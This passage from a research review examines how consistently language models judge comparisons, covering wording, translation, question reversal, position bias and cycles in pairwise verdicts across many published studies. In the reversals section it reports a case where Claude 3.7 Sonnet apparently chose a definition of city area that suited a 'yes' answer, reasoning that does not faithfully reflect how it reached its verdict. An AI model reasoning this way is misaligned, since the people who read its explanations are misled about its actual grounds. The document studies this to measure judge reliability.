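In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 LLM judges the same items under two differently worded instructions. In one task the judge chose which of two passages better answered a query, and in another which of two responses was better. On average, judges agreed with themselves less often across wordings than on exact repeats, by 3.4 percentage points for passages and 4.5 for responses. The drops were only 1.2 and 1.9 points for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, but 7.0 and 13.1 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. After allowing for the similarity of judges from the same developer, the researchers could not establish that either average drop exceeded 2 points, the smallest they considered practically important.

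The pairs were fairly easy, though. Human assessors had graded one passage in each pair fully relevant and rejected the other, and a clear majority of human votes favored one response in each pair of responses. Judgments of closer pairs would probably flip more often, as they do with swaps.

Rewording lowered the same judges' consistency much more, by 18.1 points, when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Part of the difference comes from the scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points, still more than for either comparison. The tasks used different texts, so this is only modest evidence that comparisons are steadier than numerical ratings.

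*JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a small test of three. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on 2 of 48 paraphrased requests and on 2 of 96 exact repeats. With so few cases, the true rate of changed verdicts on paraphrases could be from under 1% to about 14%.

Larger effects sometimes come from paraphrases that change more than the wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that two instructions for the same comparison led to different majority verdicts in a quarter of cases. One instruction listed criteria, including correctness and completeness, and asked for a label only. The other asked which response "better satisfies the user request" and told the judge to think step by step. A judge could reasonably answer these differently. Paraphrases can also change too little. Lehmann and colleagues found that three wordings of each question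 comparing quantities usually produced the same answer, but for buildings, all three asked "Which building is taller?" and differed only in how they told the model to format its reply.

Wording can also affect how consistent a model's answers are with each other. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures the smallest share of comparisons that would have to be reversed to remove every cycle. For preferences between names, this share ranged from 10% to 28% across prompts, excluding one outlier. The two prompts with the least consistent answers asked which name the model would "personally endorse" and which was its "preferred option".

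A single word in a prompt can make a model more likely to answer with that word. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 arithmetic problems comparing two people, for example on how long each spends on home maintenance. They asked six models whether the second person's total was "more", "less" or "equal". With neutral wording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "more" in 26% of the cases where that was wrong, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B did so in 93%. Adding "more", "less" or "equal" to the prompt generally increased errors towards the added word. Models rarely answered "equal" wrongly with neutral wording, but when the prompt included "equal", the rate of this error rose to as much as 94%. Letting the models write out their reasoning reduced the effect.

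Some of these prompts added a remark such as "Person A often spends more", which is a kind of evidence, although the figures in the problem should override it. Others only asked a question containing the word. The most direct form of this bias can arise when a prompt asks whether A is "more", "less" or "equally" likely, but not when it asks the model to name the more likely claim, because "more" is then not a possible answer.

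### Translations

In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on 11,478 exam questions in each of 15 languages. Each judge chose between the correct answer and a wrong one. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less so in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. These gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering.

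Since the questions were translations of one another, an accuracy gap sets a minimum for how many verdicts changed. A judge that scored 90% in English and 60% in Yoruba would have changed its verdict on at least 30% of the questions. Its ordering could still be stable within each language, because the changes may come from poor comprehension of Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B scored close to chance in both African languages.

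The researchers then paired an English answer with one in another language and told the judges to ignore the language. They compared each judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English with its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. When the question was in English, most models were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which indicates a preference for English answers. The models differed when the question was in the other language: Aya Expanse 32B still almost always preferred the English answer, while M-Prometheus 14B, which was trained as a multilingual judge, almost always preferred the answer in the question's language. Zhou and colleagues found that, for most models, the language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question.

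Judges may favour English because it is usually more predictable to them, but the data only partly support this explanation. The correlation between preference and unpredictability was about −0.3 to −0.4, and the language of an answer still helped predict the judge's choice after accounting for unpredictability, especially for languages with little training data. A preference for English could bias comparisons of likelihood when a prompt states one claim in English and quotes the other from a foreign-language source, and swapping the claims' positions would not remove that bias.

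### Reversals

Reversing the question can expose position bias even when the claims stay in the same order. The model in the earlier example, with a lean of 0.5 towards A and a bias of 1 towards the first claim, picks A as more likely 82% of the time when A comes first. When asked which claim is *less* likely, it leans away from A by 0.5, but the bias still favours A by 1, so it still picks A most of the time (62%).

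Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, ran an early systematic test of such reversals. They asked ten models which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and whether one event in a story happened later than another. They also swapped the items and, separately, reversed the question, for example by replacing "better coherence" with "worse coherence". Transitivity was the share of random sets of five items without a cycle. These are some of the scores for summaries, in percent:

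| Model | Transitivity | Swap consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.6 | 59.3 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 76.1 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1 | 59.9 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 84.9 |
| Coin flips | 11.7 | 50 | 50 |

The three scores can differ widely for the same model. Mistral 7B was among the most transitive models, yet its negation consistency was close to chance. If a constant bias towards one position were the only problem, swap and negation consistency would be equal, because a model would fail either test exactly when that bias was stronger than its preference between the summaries. Llama 3 8B's negation consistency is 27 points below its swap consistency, so the word "worse" must have caused another problem, such as a misreading or a stronger position bias. Llama 2 13B's negation consistency is higher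 than its swap consistency, which can happen when the position bias switches sides as the question changes from "better" to "worse". For example, a judge that always picked the first summary as better and the second as worse would be perfectly negation-consistent but fail every swap test.

The transitivity scores are weaker evidence of consistent judgment than they appear. Liu and colleagues collected verdicts in both orders, but their published algorithm for finding cycles uses only one order per pair, always showing the item listed earlier first. A model that always chose the first item would therefore score 100%. Mistral 7B reversed its verdict on 40% of pairs in the swap test, so some of its 95.1% transitivity score probably comes from the fixed order.

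This may also help explain why, to the researchers' surprise, transitivity fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. It stayed the same in the other. For Llama 2 7B on summaries, it dropped from 88.3% to 42.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning applied different standards to different pairs. But on document relevance, swap consistency rose for nine of the ten models while transitivity fell for nine, and random variation in the reasoning would tend to lower both. The pattern fits a weaker position bias, which would make verdicts more consistent under swaps but remove some of the transitivity that came from showing each pair in a fixed order. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require building the graph from both orders.

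Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write ten paraphrases of each comparison prompt. Agreement with human judgments was generally higher for paraphrases with higher swap consistency, so a researcher could use swap tests to choose between wordings without knowing the right answers.

### Training a model to be consistent

The same paper introduces REPAIR, a method that removes contradictions from training data. Liu and colleagues started with people's comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of the labels to simulate noise. REPAIR ranks each set of summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and then generates the comparisons that the ranking implies. This roughly doubled the data. A further version added the same comparisons with the question reversed. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on each dataset and obtained these scores, in percent:

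| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Swap consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| REPAIR with reversals | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the improvement in transitivity and swap consistency came from training on the noisy comparisons. REPAIR added about three points to each, using twice as much data. In a separate test with equal amounts of data, REPAIR still raised both scores, but agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%.

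The last column is the most relevant to reversals. After REPAIR, the model gave the same verdict in both orders on 91% of pairs, but it contradicted itself on 39% when the question changed from "better" to "worse". Only training on reversed questions fixed this. An unstable ordering can't be the main cause of these contradictions, because the ordering became much steadier after REPAIR but negation consistency didn't improve. More likely, the model had learned to answer one question without learning how the other relates to it.

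### Larger and smaller, yes and no

Larger models seem to have less trouble with reversals. Lehmann and colleagues asked ten models which of two rivers, cities or other items was larger, and which was smaller. Accuracy tended to be lower for "smaller", but the gap shrank with model size and was negligible for Qwen3 32B. But equal accuracy does not guarantee consistency. A model that answers each question correctly for 80% of pairs could contradict itself on anywhere from none to 40% of them, depending on how many pairs it gets wrong on both questions.

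A model's answer to a yes/no question can also reflect a preference for one of the answer words. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was "a wise choice" in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a dry room, and also used reversed wordings such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" A preference for "no" lowers a model's apparent approval of tools under the first wording and raises it under the second, so comparing the two separates the preference from the model's actual threshold for approval. Four of the 16 models, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4 32B, mainly showed a preference for the word "no". The other twelve still had a high threshold after the correction.

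Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" can depend on how its answer is measured. *Beyond Calibration* tested Qwen3.8 27B on 480 pairs of questions, each pair asking about a statement and its negation. The model's first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" for both in 4. The probabilities it stated in words favoured "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in 10. These questions were about single statements, but "Is A more likely than B?" is open to the same bias towards "yes" or "no". Asking the model to name the more likely claim removes that bias.

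None of these experiments asked which of two claims is *less* likely, so the negation consistency of current models on that question remains unmeasured.

### Unstable ordering or different question?

A model's answers can conflict because it has no settled ordering, or because it took the two questions to be about different things. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a case that is hard to classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" in 8 of 10 tries when asked whether the city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad, and in 9 of 10 when asked whether Pavlohrad has a smaller area than Mérida. Sources give Mérida's area as either 27 or 59 square kilometres. The model relied more on narrow definitions of the city when a small area would support a "yes".

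Two reasonable readings of "area" could produce such a conflict, but here the model's answer seems to have determined which reading it used. A researcher could define "area" in the prompt and ask again. If the conflict disappeared, it would have depended on the ambiguity, and if it persisted, the model would have no consistent ranking of the two cities even under a single definition.

Some reversals are not true opposites. A person can neither approve nor oppose an act, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) acknowledges that neither of its two ways of reversing a moral question produces a perfect logical complement. "More likely" and "less likely" are exact opposites except when the claims tie, so a model that picks the same claim for both questions can't be excused on those grounds. It might still be excused by the vagueness that Snow describes, because it could pick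 a detailed but typical scenario as more likely because it is typical and as less likely because it is rare.

The pattern of failures can help to tell the causes apart. Negation consistency would be about 50% if answers changed at random, and close to zero if a model ignored the word "less" and had no other bias. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 39.4% on document relevance in Liu and colleagues' test, so random variation alone is an unlikely explanation. Position bias can also push the score below 50%, but if the bias were constant, the score would have matched the model's swap consistency of 55.5%. Conflicts caused by weak preferences should occur mostly on closely matched pairs, while misreading the question should also cause conflicts on pairs with a clear answer.

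Reversing the question is a more direct test. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) gave models problems with four or five candidate answers and asked which were correct, then which were incorrect. On one problem, GPT-4 listed 9 as the correct answer and then included it among the incorrect ones. Inconsistency was scored from 0, when the two replies imply the same set of correct answers, to 100, when the sets do not overlap. GPT-4 averaged 40 and Llama 3 8B averaged 80. These scores overstate outright contradiction, because leaving a wrong answer off the second list also raises the score. A model that listed C as correct, and only D and E of five options as incorrect, would score 50 without contradicting itself.

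Several of Ahn and Yin's results suggest that the models misread the questions. Paraphrasing both questions hardly changed GPT-4's scores on two of the three datasets. Across the six models, scores correlated at 0.67 with error rates on a separate test of understanding negation, though six models is a small sample. Adding a sentence explaining that incorrect options "are simply the options different from the correct ones" lowered GPT-4's score on mathematics problems. That explanation should help little if a model has no settled view of which answers are right.

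Even a model that passes all these tests may rank claims consistently for only one kind of prompt. Wolfram and Schein's *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* examines whether GPT-4o repeats its mistakes. Correct answers agree because they match the facts, but repeated mistakes suggest that the answers come from the same internal information. GPT-4o made the same mistakes across phrasings and languages, but it often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. Wolfram and Schein conclude that its answers may not reflect a single model of the world. Similarly, a model's ranking could stay the same across every paraphrase of "Which is more likely?" and still disagree with its answers when a researcher asks about each claim separately or has it bet on them.

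## How often do comparisons form cycles?

Language models' comparisons form cycles far less often than coin flips would. Published violation rates range from under 1% to over 50%, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count strict cycles among three items, some include patterns with ties, and some count every set of five items that contains at least one violation. In nearly all of these tests, models judge which of two texts is better, not which of two claims is more likely.

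### Two measures of a violation

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports the most detailed test. It uses AlpacaEval, a public ranking of chatbots based on 805 instructions. A judge picks the better of two chatbots' responses to an instruction, and AlpacaEval ranks each chatbot by how often it beats a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. This method assumes that the judge's verdicts are transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested the assumption by having GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo act as judges and compare chatbots with one another. They asked the judge twice with the responses in each order and averaged its probability of choosing each response. The judge had to choose, but the researchers treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

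The hard measure of non-transitivity is the share of instructions on which the judge's three pairwise verdicts fit no ranking, even one with ties. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.7. If it prefers A to C with probability 0.3, the verdicts form a cycle. A probability of 0.5 also counts as a violation, because the first two verdicts place A above C.

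The tie band, like the policy of treating flips as ties, can create a transitivity violation even when the preferences fit a single scale. For example, suppose a model prefers A to B with probability 0.52, B to C with probability 0.52, and A to C with probability 0.54. These probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model, but a tie band that includes 0.52 and excludes 0.54 turns them into two ties and a win.

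The soft measure uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each probability from the other two. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7 each, A should beat C with probability 0.84. If the judge gives 0.6 instead, that prediction is off by 0.24. The other two predictions are each off by 0.31. For example, 0.6 for A over C and 0.7 for B over C imply 0.39 for A over B, but the judge gave 0.7. The measure averages the three mismatches, using a standard distance between probabilities that is zero when the predicted and actual values agree.

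The two measures can disagree. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. These fit the ranking A, B, C, so the hard measure counts no cycle. It does count one if the probabilities are 0.53, 0.53 and 0.47, although each differs from its predicted value by only 0.09. The soft measure tests for more than transitivity. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the judge has a clear ranking, but its score is above zero because the Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.99 for the last pair.

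### The results for two older judges

Xu and colleagues chose four trios of chatbots, some far apart in quality and some close. These are the shares of instructions with a violation, in percent, with AlpacaEval win rates in brackets:

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo | Same, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51), Qwen1.5 72B (27), Mistral 7B (15) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
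| Yi 34B (30), Qwen1.5 72B (27), Mistral 7B (15) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o (51), Qwen1.5 72B (27), Claude 3 Sonnet (26) | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B (27), Claude 3 Sonnet (26), GPT-4 (22) | 8.5 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest for the three chatbots closest in quality. Its soft score was also higher for that trio (0.143) than for the most widely spaced one (0.112). GPT-3.5-Turbo's soft scores stayed near 0.26 for every trio.

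The tie band accounts for most of the violations. Without it, both judges' violation rates are far below the 25% that coin flips would produce. When ties are allowed, the chance rate depends on how common they are. It is 52% of triples if wins, losses and ties are equally likely, and 26% if nine verdicts in ten are ties and the rest are random. GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages cluster around 0.5, so its rate of 21% to 23% may be little better than chance.

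Without the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo looks almost perfectly transitive. Xu and colleagues suspect that once averaging cancels the position bias, near-ties are decided by other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which never produces a cycle. The tie rule can therefore make the model look close to random or close to flawless, and neither result shows that it was comparing quality.

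### How much position bias contributed

For the closest trio, all three of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts stayed the same on 217 instructions when the order of the options was swapped. There was one transitivity violation among these instructions, compared with 67 (11%) among the other 588. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave at least one order-dependent verdict on more than 96% of instructions.

This does not prove that position bias caused the 67 violations, because closely matched responses make both flips and cycles more likely. Better evidence is that averaging both orders, instead of using one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the closest trio. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations, probably because it pushed so many verdicts towards 0.5.

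Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to hidden criteria that change from pair to pair. That is plausible for a question as broad as "which is better?", but one instruction out of 217 in the closest trio is weak evidence for it.

When GPT-4-Turbo explained its reasoning before answering, its verdicts were more consistent across the two orders but less transitive. The number of instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 217 to 301, while violations of transitivity rose from 68 to 153. Liu and colleagues had found a similar drop in transitivity, but Xu and colleagues averaged both orders, so a fixed order cannot explain the drop here. One possible reason is that a judge favors one answer more strongly after writing an argument. If it then argues for A in one order and B in the other, the average is close to 0.5, where a tie or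 a trivial difference can produce a violation. Adding a checklist of criteria reduced violations only slightly, from 68 to 64.

### From single instructions to a ranking of chatbots

Xu and colleagues also compared 20 chatbots with one another and averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. None of the 1,140 possible trios formed a cycle. Cycles on individual instructions were too rare to change which chatbot won overall. For example, if 5% of instructions contain a cycle and C beats A on all of them, but A beats C on 60% of the rest, A still wins on 57% of all instructions. When they used one random order and one reply per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

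Rankings still depended on the baseline. Using each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the chatbots held the same position in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the chatbots. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons with each other. But GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher with that baseline.

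The researchers treat this as a consequence of non-transitive judging, but a perfectly transitive judge can produce it too. Suppose half the instructions are about coding and half about writing, and the responses have these true qualities:

| Chatbot | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| Baseline X | 3 | 1 |
| Baseline Y | 1 | 3 |

A judge that always picks the higher number never forms a cycle on any instruction, but its ranking of A and B across instructions can still depend on the baseline. If A beats X every time and B beats X half the time, A ranks first with X as the baseline, and if the results reverse with Y as the baseline, B ranks first. Dependence on the baseline is therefore weak evidence about whether the judge's verdicts are transitive.

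The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every chatbot with every other and uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into scores. The tournament's ranking was closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. With a correction for response length applied in both cases, the tournament raised one measure of rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4% and a stricter one from 82.1% to 86.3%. The length correction had a larger effect, since it alone had raised AlpacaEval's correlation on the first measure from 81.4% to 95.0%.

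A full tournament takes many comparisons, so the researchers also tried matching each new chatbot mainly against those with the closest current scores. With 20 chatbots, this takes five matches per new chatbot, and it performed almost as well as the full tournament. Either method could rank claims, but Bradley-Terry scores always produce a ranking, however many cycles the comparisons contain, so readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the model's answers were consistent.

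### Newer judges

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three models newer than GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on long answers to questions, many from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Each model judged which of two answers was better in three separate runs, and the majority choice counted as its verdict. GPT-4o formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

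The chance rate for these figures is probably above 25%. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable when B beats both A and C, because no cycle is then possible. Leaving out these triples raises the chance rate to 33%, and also leaving out those where B loses to both raises it to 50%. The figures would also be lower if calculated as shares of all triples.

The three judges had different cycle rates but agreed with human preferences about equally often, on 68% to 69% of pairs. Swapping the order of the answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout but hardly affected GPT-4o. This is consistent with position bias causing many of the cycles, though three judges are too few to establish it.

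The rates are much higher when a study counts the share of whole sets that contain a violation. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare responses to questions from MT-Bench and a harder collection. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 11.7% of sets of four responses and 24.3% of sets of five. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 32.4% and 54.7%. If each verdict were picked at random from win, loss and tie, about 90% of sets of four and 99% of sets of five would contain a violation, so even Llama did much better than chance.

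Most of these violations involved ties, many of which came from the rule for combining the two orders. When Wang and colleagues added the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict, GPT-4o's rates fell by about three quarters, to 2.8% and 6.0%. They also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. It had violations in 44.6% of sets of four, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge.

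Stronger recent models still have trouble with close comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, with ties allowed. In the easy version, the answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency roughly tripled on the hard version, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of cases.

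Feng and colleagues measure transitivity by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking. They count the verdicts from the two orders separately, so every flip adds at least one change, even when there is no cycle. On the harder material, human judges changed their verdict on 33% of pairs when the order was reversed, or about five of the 15 pairs per question. Reaching a ranking took 6.5 changes on average, and flips alone accounted for about five of them.

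Cycles are less common when a study removes order-dependent verdicts or compares items that differ widely. Among triples whose verdicts all stayed the same when the items were swapped, Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7%, including one in 315 for GPT-5-mini in one layout. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. JEV compared survey responses on qualities such as the economic knowledge they showed. When it compared every pair among 80 randomly chosen responses, 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) were cycles. In the earlier study that the paper replicated, language models broke transitivity in about 1% to 4% of triples. Most triples drawn from 80 varied responses have a clear order, so these rates are weak evidence about close ones.

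### What an average can hide

An average cycle rate does not show whether a judge's cycles are spread across many inputs or concentrated in a few. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) examined this using 30 news articles with eight summaries each, which gives 56 triples per article. Four judges chose the better of two summaries on one criterion, such as coherence, with no ties allowed. Across judges and criteria, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one.

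Those two results are less contradictory than they look, because every article has 56 chances to produce a cycle. If each triple had an independent 1% chance, 43% of articles would contain one. The same calculation for each judge's coherence verdicts gives the fourth column here:

| Judge | Average cycle rate | Articles with a cycle | Expected if evenly spread | Most cycles in one article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
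| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 17 |

Llama 3.1 70B's cycles were spread about evenly across articles, so its average describes a typical article well. Mistral Small 3.1 produced about 69 cycles in total, and 17 of them came from one article. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight items is 20. Mistral's verdicts contained almost no ranking for that article, but they were perfectly transitive for half of the articles.

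Some clustering of cycles is inevitable because triples share comparisons. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, that one verdict creates six cycles, one with each summary in between. Reversing the verdict on two neighbours creates no cycles and only swaps their places in the ranking. A cycle count therefore gives more weight to errors between items that are far apart in the ranking.

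These rates may also be too low. The study made 40,320 calls, which is exactly 30 articles × 28 pairs × 3 repeats × 4 judges × 4 criteria, leaving no calls for testing pairs in swapped order. If the prompts always listed the eight systems in the same order, position bias would have made the verdicts look more transitive.

A judge can produce few cycles and still judge poorly. Gupta and Kumar combined each judge's coherence verdicts into a ranking of the eight systems that wrote the summaries. Mistral Small 3.1 had no cycles in 96% of its triples, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ranking. Removing every cycle by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not bring its ranking closer to the human one. For the other judges, this changed the number of system pairs ranked in the same order as the human ranking by at most one, up or down.

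Averaging can create a ranking that a model never followed. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of seven situations and presenting each pair in both orders. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking by majority preference, including 10 of 12 for GPT-5.2. About a quarter of one percent would do so by chance. But reversing the order changed the ranking, or which triples formed cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. One of Grok's rankings almost reversed, as it would if the model mostly chose by position. When the researchers averaged over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared transitive, with very similar rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual rankings.

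### Which claim is more likely?

No published study appears to have tested transitivity by asking "Which claim is more likely?" over a varied set of claims, so how often current models' answers would form cycles is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from questions about quantities, where Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong stochastic transitivity even in comparisons of city populations and half-lives.

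The judge studies are also evidence of how the question format affects comparisons of likelihood, because position bias, near-ties and random variation do not depend on whether the prompt says "better" or "more likely". As in those studies, cycles should be concentrated among closely matched items. Here those are claims to which the model gives similar probabilities, and ranking them in the wrong order does the least harm.

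Hidden criteria should matter less in comparisons of likelihood than in judgments of what is "better", because likelihood is a single standard. Studies of models as judges may therefore overstate how often comparisons of likelihood form cycles, unless models interpret "likely" differently from pair to pair.

Judge studies may also underestimate how often cycles occur, because their judges compare similar things, either answers to the same question or summaries of the same article. A varied set of claims would include comparisons between a drug trial and a football match or an election. A model might rank claims consistently within each topic but not across topics, relying on fame for one pair and vivid detail for another. Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons come closest to this, since they involve unlike things such as disloyalty and unfairness, and 24 of their 60 sets fitted no single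 ranking.

A direct test could be small. Twenty claims from several topics make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 380 questions before any repeats. If the test included some claims that are nearly equally likely, and reported cycles within topics separately from cycles across them, it would show whether the findings of the judge studies also hold for judgments of likelihood.

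## Are the cycles noise, or several orderings at once?

A model whose comparisons fit no single ranking may have one ordering that it applies unreliably, several orderings that it switches between, or no ordering, because it compares each pair by a standard that depends on the pair. The difference matters to anyone trying to extract an ordering of confidence. If the model has one ordering, repeating the questions and averaging the answers reduces the noise. If it has several, the average is a blend that may match none of them, as it did for three of the five models in Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons. If it has none, averaging can still produce a ranking, but that ranking is an artifact of the averaging.

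### What each explanation predicts

*Utility Engineering* assumes one ordering with noise. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x), and in any one comparison its value varies around that average with variance σ²(x). If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, then

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a gap in standard deviations into a probability, so that a gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%. The outcome with the higher average always wins most of the time, so majority verdicts can't form a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity can still fail. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time, because C's large variance blurs every comparison that involves C.

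The classic example of several orderings comes from voting. Suppose a third of voters rank three candidates ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Each voter is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, as with the three orders of river lengths described earlier. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two thirds to one third. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a version with one person. An adviser always picks the nearest of three meeting places, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her combined choices form the same cycle. A model that answered from each ordering a third of the time would also produce it.

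Two orderings are enough to break the strong condition. If 60% of replies follow ABC and 40% follow CAB, A beats B every time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, but the strong condition requires A to beat C every time. A majority cycle needs at least three orderings, because with only two, the majority result for each pair matches the more common ordering.

Mixtures of orderings have a limit of their own. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A", since all three together are a cycle. Averaging over rankings cannot raise that total, so under any mixture

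P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

This limit is called the triangle inequality, and the voting example reaches it exactly. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast that example with an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these choices, even though the majorities form a ranking, because A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time. The adviser chooses C over A 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2.

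A person's or model's choices can be systematic even if they fit no ordering. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles, A to E, in which the chance of winning rises in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in the chance of winning will choose the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the difference in chance between A and E is too large to ignore, so the same person chooses E over A. A model could judge claims in a similar way if, for example, it chose the more vivid claim unless the other was far more common.

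The explanations overlap more than their names suggest:

| Explanation | Weak condition | Strong condition | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per item, equal independent noise | holds | holds | holds |
| One score per item, bell-curve noise of unequal size | holds | can fail | holds |
| One ordering, with a separate error rate below 50% for each pair | holds | can fail | can fail |
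| Several orderings | can fail | can fail | holds |
| No ordering | can fail | can fail | can fail |

Every draw of noise puts the items in some order, so noisy scores are a special case of several orderings. This is why the first two rows both satisfy the triangle inequality. A failure of the strong condition rules out only the first row.

### The case for one noisy ordering

*Utility Engineering* fitted its model to the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Larger models produced fewer cycles. The largest had cycles in under 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The fitted scores also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. GPT-4o's scores stayed strongly correlated when the researchers reworded the questions or translated them into six other languages.

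This is good evidence that one ordering describes most of those choices. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons, because few triples are hard to order when the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid. The model was also asked which outcome it would prefer, not which was more likely.

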